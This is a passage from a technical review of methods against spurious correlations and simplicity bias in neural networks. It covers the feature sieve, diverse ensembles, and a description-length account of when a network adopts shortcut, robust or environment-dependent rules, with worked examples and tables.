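In these tests, the researchers still used validation images with group labels to choose when to cluster, though they considered only the first one or two passes. They also tried SPARE on ordinary photographs with no known spurious features, inspected the clusters by eye, and found that the network associated green leaves with insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the frog images most affected by this association from 80.8% to 92.3%.

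### The feature sieve

SPARE changes which examples a network sees. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, change the network's early layers instead. They attach a small auxiliary classifier partway through the network and alternate between two steps:

1. Identify: the main network trains as usual, and the auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from the features available at its layer. Its gradients don't reach the main network, so it can only find features that are already there.
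2. Erase: at regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary classifier and adjusts the layers before it until the classifier gives every class the same probability. The loss for this step is the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and a uniform distribution.

The sieve removes whatever features a classifier partway through the network can use, so the later layers have to learn other features. OccamNet also has such classifiers, but it trains the early layers to supply them with useful features.

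On BAR, the photographs of human actions in typical places, the sieve scored 65.8% without using any validation images from unusual places. Ordinary training scored 35.3%, but that is far below what Shrestha and colleagues measured for a pretrained ResNet-18 and close to what they measured without pretraining. Tiwari and Shenoy used pretrained weights for the sieve, so pretraining may account for part of the 30-point difference. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet models often misclassify, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 40.0%.

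When two features both predict the label perfectly in training, the sieve's results depend heavily on the validation data. Tiwari and Shenoy chose the sieve's position and strength using images in which only one of the features still predicted the label. On coloured digits, the sieve scored 99.5% when that feature was shape, compared with 57.0% for ordinary training, and 99.6% when it was colour. Shah and colleagues' collages were harder. With validation images in which only the photograph predicted the class, the sieve scored 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training and 50% for chance. Suppressing the digit therefore did not ensure that the network learned to recognize the photograph well.

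### A set of models that use different features

The methods so far try to produce one good model. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues train many models at once and leave the choice until later. The models share a feature extractor, but each has its own small classifier. The loss adds up their ordinary classification losses and a penalty for every pair of models i and j:

λ · Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

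where hₖ holds the features of training example k, and ∇gᵢ is the gradient of model i's highest class score with respect to those features. The gradient shows which features the model responds to, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if two models both respond only to the digit in a collage, their gradients might both be (1, 0), and the product is 1. If one of them switches to the photograph, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the product falls to 0. Since all the models still have to fit the training labels, some of them must find more complex features.

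Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four images, each of which predicted the label. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each set on each part of the collage, where chance is 50%. The last column is for models trained on collages in which only that part predicted the label.

| Part of the collage | 32 models, no penalty | 96 models, with penalty | Trained on that part alone |
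|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

Without the penalty, every model used only the digit. The difference in the number of models doesn't explain the improvement, because 32 models with the penalty also found all four features. Most of those models specialized in one part.

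Nothing in the training data shows which of these models is right. Teney and colleagues stress that the choice needs outside information, such as a few images from different conditions or an expert who inspects what each model responds to. On BAR, the best of 64 models scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. Teney and colleagues picked both models by test accuracy, so these figures show what a perfect choice would achieve. A randomly chosen model scored 64.4% on average with the penalty and 62.0% without it. Spectral decoupling did about as well on BAR, at 67.0% for the best model, but didn't help on the collages.

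### When the core feature is equally easy or easier

Clark and colleagues explicitly assume that overly simple patterns are unlikely to hold outside the training data. SPARE and the feature sieve also depend on the spurious feature being easier to find, unless validation data are used to correct the choice. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that the simple feature may sometimes be the best one. Teney and colleagues' penalty doesn't favour either feature, but the person choosing the model has to know which one is spurious.

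Whether a feature is easier depends on the dataset as well as the feature itself. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) describes networks that recognized the digit when colour was a weak predictor and switched to colour when it became a strong one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simplified network. The spurious feature is learned first if

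βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of bias-aligned examples. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core one. At α = 0.75, it has to be twice as strong.

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when the core and spurious features are closer in difficulty. Their inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, with separate positions for each feature. In one version, each feature is the product of the values at its positions, for example four positions for the spurious feature and ten for the core one. Networks learned the spurious product well before the core one, and both SPARE and Just Train Twice identified the bias-conflicting examples. In the other version, each feature is a sum of growing products, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which a network can learn one term at a time. In this version, networks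 learned parts of both features at the same time.

In this second version, neither method reliably found the bias-conflicting examples. The overlap between the examples they picked and the bias-conflicting ones, as a share of all examples in either set, stayed below 50%. Giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. The same happened on a harder dataset of image collages. Qiu and colleagues argue that common benchmarks make such methods look more general than they are, because the spurious features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features.

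Newer methods still rely on some difference between the core and spurious features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* argues that a single difficulty score per example, such as its loss, can't measure the two separately. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) groups examples by their position in the network's internal feature space, without assuming that features such as colour are spurious. In its main illustration, however, the grouping works because the spurious feature, colour, is stronger than the core feature, shape.

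If the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one, these methods could do harm where ordinary training would not. Nam and colleagues call the bias "benign" in such cases. Their example was naming a digit's colour, a task on which ordinary training worked almost perfectly. A mixed-capacity ensemble trained on this task would probably leave the colour to the small model and push the large one towards the digit. The feature sieve would erase the colour from the early layers unless the validation data showed that this reduced accuracy. Validation images with the same bias as the training set would do little to reveal the problem, because digit and colour match in 99% of them and a model that read only the digit would still look accurate.

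## When a simplicity prior helps and when the benefit disappears

Methods that use a weak model to find spurious features fail when the core feature is about as easy to learn. A built-in preference for simplicity has a related weakness, because it favours the simpler rule whether that rule uses the bird or the background. Marty and colleagues propose a way to calculate which rule a network will adopt. They measure both a rule's complexity and the penalty for its errors in bits, so lower complexity can offset more errors. Which rule the network adopts then depends on the number of training examples.

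### The price of a rule

Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of N images to a receiver who already has the images. The sender can first transmit a rule that predicts the labels, and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover them exactly. Describing the rule p takes L(p) bits. Each label y then takes −log₂ p(y|x) bits, where p(y|x) is the probability that the rule gives to the label for image x. A label with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three. The total is

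J(p) = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x)

According to the minimum description length principle, the best rule is the one with the smallest total. Some of the label cost may be unavoidable, because the image doesn't fully determine the label. Every rule pays this part equally, so it can't affect the choice. Without it, the average total is

L(p) + N · D(p)

where D(p) is the number of excess bits per label. The sender pays L once but pays D for every example. If the image fully determines a yes-or-no label, a rule that is right 89% of the time and states its confidence accurately has a D of about 0.5 bits. For a rule that is right 98.7% of the time, D is about 0.1.

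Marty and colleagues assume that the data come from several environments, such as different cameras, in which the spurious features relate to the label in different ways. They compare three rules:

- The shortcut rule uses a simple spurious feature, such as the texture of water. It has a low L and a high D.
- The robust rule uses only the core feature.
- The environment-dependent rule works out from details of the image which environment it comes from, then uses whatever predicts the label there. It has the lowest D and the highest L, and it can fail in a new environment.

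### The range in which the robust rule wins

Two rules cost the same when the simpler one's savings on L equal its extra cost on the labels. With the subscripts s, r and e for the shortcut, robust and environment-dependent rules, this happens at

N_min = (L_r − L_s) / (D_s − D_r)

N_max = (L_e − L_r) / (D_r − D_e)

The robust rule needs the fewest total bits between these two numbers. For example, suppose the three rules have lengths of 100, 2,000 and 20,000 bits and need 0.5, 0.1 and 0 excess bits per label. Then N_min is 1,900/0.4 = 4,750 and N_max is 18,000/0.1 = 180,000. The table gives the total bits for each rule, with the lowest total in bold.

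| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust | Environment-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **600** | 2,100 | 20,000 |
| 7,000 | 3,600 | **2,700** | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 25,100 | **7,000** | 20,000 |
| 250,000 | 125,100 | 27,000 | **20,000** |

With very few examples, describing even the shortcut takes more bits than it saves. If the two labels are equally common, sending them directly takes one bit each, which adds up to fewer bits than using the shortcut when there are fewer than 200 examples. Marty and colleagues argue that memorization is the rational solution when data are this scarce.

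The robust rule may also never have the shortest total description length. At 39,800 examples, the shortcut and the environment-dependent rule both have a total of 20,000 bits. If the robust rule itself were longer than 16,020 bits, its total would be higher than theirs at that point, and the preferred rule would change directly from the shortcut to the environment-dependent rule.

The lower limit also explains why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the photographs in the collages. The digit and the photograph each predicted the label perfectly, so D was zero for both rules. Training on more collages therefore never offsets the photograph rule's extra length.

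### Doubling the preference for simplicity

Marty and colleagues did not study what happens when a designer strengthens the preference for simplicity, but one can illustrate it by multiplying every L by a factor c. This multiplies both ends of the range by c. With c = 2, the robust rule wins between 9,500 and 360,000 examples instead of between 4,750 and 180,000.

| Training examples | Cheapest rule, c = 1 | Cheapest rule, c = 2 | Effect of the stronger prior |
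|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Shortcut | Shortcut | None |
| 7,000 | Robust | Shortcut | Harmful |
| 50,000 | Robust | Robust | None |
| 250,000 | Environment-dependent | Robust | Helpful |
| 500,000 | Environment-dependent | Environment-dependent | None |

The same change in the prior thus hurts at 7,000 examples and helps at 250,000. Near the lower end of this range, the main alternative to the core feature is something simpler, so Shah and colleagues' warning applies. Near the upper end, the main alternative is a rule that combines many cues, so Shrestha and colleagues' hope applies.

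In this model, doubling the weight on L has the same effect as discarding half of the data, because 2L + ND is twice L + (N/2)D. Marty and colleagues similarly describe limiting the amount of training data as a form of regularization. For a real network, however, discarding data also makes the learned rule less accurate, so a stronger prior would be better if a designer could control its strength precisely.

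### Measuring a rule's length by how fast a network learns it

No program can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary rule, so Marty and colleagues estimate it by prequential coding. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a network and a training procedure, and then send the labels in order:

1. Both train the network on the labels sent so far.
2. The sender encodes the next label using the network's prediction.
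3. Both add that label to the training set and repeat.

At the end, the receiver can train the final network without any further information. The labels have therefore paid for the network too, and its share of the cost is the extra loss from the period before it had learned the rule:

L ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ|xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples and p_N is the final one. Suppose the loss averages 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.4 for the next 900 and 0.1 after that. The estimated length is 100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.3 = 360 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. Retraining after every label would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrain only at exponentially growing dataset sizes.

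They do this separately for each feature, on images in which all the other features are shuffled so that they carry no information about the label. This avoids the circularity in the account by Nam and colleagues, who judged which feature was easier from the outcome of the competition between features. However, isolating the features requires knowing what they are. The length also depends on the network, since a design that already suits a feature will learn it from fewer examples.

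### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. They coloured the digits and, in some experiments, added a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. In one environment, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

The first scenario, which had no watermark, tested the switch from the shortcut to the robust rule. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels, while the digit predicted all of them.

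The second scenario tested the switch from the robust rule to the environment-dependent one. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so a rule based on the digit could reach at most 85% accuracy. Each environment had its own 50 random watermark patterns, so the watermark identified an image's environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could combine watermark and colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

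To measure reliance on each feature, Marty and colleagues tested the networks on images in which only that feature predicted the label. They also shuffled the feature across ordinary test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. They defined the observed switch as the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

In both scenarios, the networks switched main features at about the predicted dataset size. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but real networks changed gradually and relied partly on both features near the crossover. Part of this difference arises because the theory's candidates include partly learned versions of each rule but no rule that mixes features.

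The researchers then varied the task:

- Making colour less predictive caused the switch from colour to digit to happen at a smaller dataset size, as the formula for N_min implies.
- Making the digit less predictive caused the switch from digit to watermark to happen at a smaller size, as the formula for N_max implies.
- They also changed the number of watermark patterns. Their text predicts that more patterns delay the switch to the watermark, but the caption of the corresponding graph gives the opposite direction. The formula supports the text, since a longer environment-dependent rule raises N_max.

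Across all these settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee because every prediction could be wrong by the same factor.

This is good evidence that data quantity, complexity and predictiveness together determine which feature a small network uses. The network stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show whether strengthening its simplicity bias would move the switching points as in the illustration above. The test covered only networks with two hidden layers and images 32 pixels wide, partly because each estimate of L requires training many networks from scratch. Marty and colleagues also note that natural images contain many partly predictive features that are hard to separate, so there may be no single dominant feature to predict.

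### When a network fails to find the cheaper rule

The theory assumes that training finds the simplest rule. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail when a feature is hard to learn. The inputs are strings of d bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A network that misses even one of the relevant bits has no useful information about the label, and the rule is harder to learn for longer strings.

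Paren compared fully connected networks with small transformers. With 10,000 training steps, the fully connected networks reliably learned 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples and 22-bit strings from 80,000. The transformers behaved differently, and the table shows their accuracy on 18-bit strings, first with 10,000 steps and then with a step count proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | Fixed steps: training | Fixed steps: test | Proportional steps: training | Proportional steps: test |
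|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

When the number of training steps was fixed, more data eventually made the transformers worse, because they no longer had time to fit even the training set. Increasing the steps in proportion to the dataset size solved this for 18 bits. With 22 bits, though, a transformer trained on 240,000 examples reached only 77.1% training accuracy, compared with 90.4% for one trained on 24,000, even though the first trained for ten times as many steps. So even if a larger dataset justifies a complex core feature in principle, a network may be unable to learn it in the time available.

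Paren also added competing features. In one dataset, five simple features each predicted 60% of the labels and one complex feature predicted all of them. When every batch contained new examples, fully connected networks improved, but transformers often did worse and failed to learn the complex feature when its string was long. In another dataset, five features became steadily more predictive and harder to learn. Transformers did better on this dataset with 8,000 examples, reaching almost 78%, and fully connected networks did better with much more data.

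Paren attributes these differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, which makes them resistant to noise but poor at learning complex features. That agrees with the theory's lower limit, below which a stronger bias does harm. But the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different learning rates and regularization, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of simplicity bias.

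### How strength and correlation combine

Strength and correlation also affect how early a network learns a feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives its condition for learning the spurious feature first,

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

from the first moment of training. Here β is a feature's strength and α the share of bias-aligned examples. The network starts with no preference for either class, so every example pushes equally hard towards its own label. For the core feature, all these pushes agree, and its contribution to the score grows at a rate of β_c/2. For the spurious feature, bias-conflicting examples push the other way. They cancel an equal number of bias-aligned ones, which leaves a share of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1 and a rate of βₛ(2α − 1)/2.

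Suppose the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core one, with βₛ = 2 and β_c = 1. If 90% of the examples are bias-aligned, the spurious contribution grows at a rate of 0.8 and the core contribution at 0.5. On a bias-conflicting image, these contributions oppose each other, so the score for the correct label falls at a rate of 0.3. If only 70% are bias-aligned, the spurious rate is 0.4, and the score for the correct label rises at a rate of 0.1.

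A prior that made the spurious feature four times as strong as the core feature, instead of twice, would lower the share of bias-aligned examples needed for the spurious feature to be learned first from 75% to 62.5%. If the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one, the spurious feature is not learned first, however strong the correlation. However, the condition describes only the start of training and assumes that separate parts of the network process the two features.

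What happens later in training depends on whether enough exceptions to the shortcut remain. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network trained on new examples at every step. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The label is −x₁x₂, so neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts it alone. A third coordinate, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

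The weights on the third coordinate provably grow exponentially fast at first. Once the network classifies the bias-aligned examples confidently, learning slows and the core feature stays suppressed. If λ shrinks quickly enough as the number of coordinates grows, accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones. This happens even when the training set is about as large as the network would need to learn the core feature alone. If λ stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature too, in a separate group of units, without forgetting the spurious one.

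This fits the description-length theory, in which exceptions lengthen the shortcut's total description. Suppose the core rule makes no errors and is 1,900 bits longer than the shortcut. If the shortcut predicts 75% of the labels, encoding its exceptions adds 0.81 bits per label, and the core rule gives the shorter total description after about 2,300 examples. At 95% it takes about 6,600 examples, and at 99% about 23,500.

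Correlation with the label may also make a spurious feature easier to learn. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut increased with its correlation to the true label.

When the spurious correlation is weak, there is little to correct. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested several methods for separating core and spurious features inside a network, using test images in which the training correlation was reversed. On artificial digits, the methods did not substantially improve on ordinary training when the correlation was 85% or lower. At 95%, most of them improved the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, by about 5–10%. Results on chest X-rays were more variable. These methods don't use a simplicity prior, but OccamNet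 does, and it shows a similar pattern on Biased MNIST, with no clear advantage at 75% correlation and a large one at 95%.

### Further checks of the optimizer comparison

The strength of the spurious feature also decided which optimizer did better in the comparison by Dragutinović and colleagues, where SGD beat Muon when the spurious pixel was faint and lost to it when the pixel was bright. They explain this with a linear network in which the time gradient descent needs to learn a feature is inversely proportional to the feature's strength.

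To check whether the result depended on a perfect correlation, the researchers removed the pixel from 5% or 10% of the training images. All the optimizers then did almost perfectly on digits without a pixel, so the researchers used a harder test, in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. SGD again did better with faint pixels and lost more accuracy as the pixels became brighter. Adam could also do worse than SGD.

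A linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could identify both the digit and the pixel, whichever of the two optimizers had trained the network. The networks had therefore learned both features, and the choice of optimizer changed only how much each one counted in the prediction. At the standard brightness, SGD's preference for the digit remained stable over 100 passes through the data. These were small convolutional networks, and the researchers leave open what happens in large models.

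### A penalty on large weights

Regularisation adds another simplicity preference, for small weights. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses a linear model in which the label depends only on the core feature, which is correlated with the spurious one. Training minimises the squared error plus a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The paper measures reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core part of each input with an unrelated one and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

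Without a penalty, and with more examples than input coordinates, this covariance is zero on average. It rises as the penalty increases, then falls back towards zero when the penalty is very strong. A small example shows why. Suppose there is one core coordinate, which equals the label, and one spurious coordinate. Both have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the data are unlimited. The solution is then

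| Penalty λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight / core weight | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The penalty depends on squared weights, so splitting the weight between two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. At λ = 10, the covariance is small only because both weights are small. The model relies on the spurious feature more, relative to the core feature, than it does under weaker penalties. A classifier needs only the sign of the output, so the very strong penalty would not improve it.

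With enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where increasing the penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. Someone who tunes the penalty on data from the same source as the training set will therefore get a model with some reliance on that feature. The analysis also links reliance to the simplicity of the spurious feature, measured by how strongly its parts vary together, as the pixels of a blue background do. In a test with photographs of boats and trucks, making the background pixels vary more independently reduced reliance on the background.

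Network structure can add a penalty of this kind even if the designer doesn't. For a very wide network whose first layer is random and fixed, the analysis proves that training without a penalty is nearly equivalent to linear regression with a penalty of

(m/n) · r

where m is the number of input coordinates, n is the number of examples and r measures how non-linear the activation function is. With 800 coordinates, 2,000 examples and tanh activations, the effective penalty was about 0.05 and the model relied on the spurious feature. With a nearly linear activation function, it was about 0.005 and there was almost no reliance. In this setting, then, a stronger built-in preference makes the problem worse until the penalty is large enough to shrink all the outputs.

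### What the prior counts as simple

Multiplying every L by the same factor is the least favourable way to model an architecture, because it can never change which of two rules is shorter. A real design may add more to the length of some rules than others. In the earlier example, the shortcut takes 100 bits and the robust rule 2,000. A design could add one bit for every image location a rule uses, and the bird might cover 500 locations. These numbers are invented, and OccamNet doesn't add bits this way directly, but the example shows how the location of the spurious feature matters.

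| Spurious feature | Shortcut length | Robust rule length | Examples needed for the robust rule to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without the charge | 100 | 2,000 | 4,750 |
| Background, 3,000 locations | 3,100 | 2,500 | Wins from the start |
| The bird's colour, 500 locations | 600 | 2,500 | 4,750 |
| Watermark, 32 locations | 132 | 2,500 | 5,920 |

A penalty on the image area a model uses removes the advantage of a large background, doesn't discourage reliance on a cue on the bird itself, and favours a small watermark. OccamNet's results on Biased MNIST are consistent with the first two cases, since the model nearly stopped using the letters elsewhere in the image but still relied on the digit's colour.

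The complexity penalty could also do harm if the bird filled most of the picture. With 3,000 locations for the bird and 500 for the background, the robust rule would take 5,000 bits and the shortcut 600, so the robust rule would need 11,000 examples to be preferred over the shortcut. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that less is known about how well existing methods reduce reliance on spurious features when the size and location of the core feature change.

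A simplicity prior can also be too strong, even if it measures a relevant kind of simplicity. On Colored-MNIST, performance on the digit was best at an intermediate preferred complexity.

Pretraining changes the lengths too. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has less left to learn for the robust rule because it has already absorbed much of the structure that rule needs. If pretraining cut the robust rule from 2,000 to 500 bits in the original example, the learner would prefer it from 1,000 examples instead of 4,750. A stronger simplicity prior would then have less opportunity to do harm on small datasets, but also less to correct on medium-sized ones. If pretraining also cut the environment-dependent rule from 20,000 to 5,000 bits, the upper limit would fall to 45,000 examples, and a stronger prior could help above that point. Marty and colleagues didn't test pretrained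 networks, so this remains a prediction.

The table lists when a stronger simplicity prior should help. Most of the experimental support comes from small or artificial datasets.

| Condition | Benefit likely | Benefit small, absent or reversed | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative simplicity | The core rule is simpler than its main rival, such as a rule that combines many cues | The spurious feature is simpler or stronger than the core feature | Shah and colleagues; Dragutinović and colleagues |
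| Data quantity | There are enough examples for ordinary training to adopt complex, environment-specific cues | There are too few examples to justify the core rule, or ordinary training already finds it | Marty and colleagues, with the effect of a stronger prior untested |
| Correlation strength | Ordinary training fails, but enough exceptions remain to reveal the core feature | The correlation is moderate and does little damage, or so strong that almost no exceptions remain | Shrestha and colleagues; LaBonte and Muthukumar |
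| Location of the cue | The cue lies away from the object, and the prior limits image area | The cue is part of the object or takes up less space than it | Shrestha and colleagues, on Biased MNIST |
| Pretraining | Pretraining has made environment-specific cues cheap to learn | Pretraining has already made the core feature cheap enough for ordinary training to use | Theory only |
| Match between the prior and the core feature | The core feature counts as simple by the measure built into the network | The core feature counts as complex by that measure, or the prior is too strong for it | Teney and colleagues, on Colored-MNIST |
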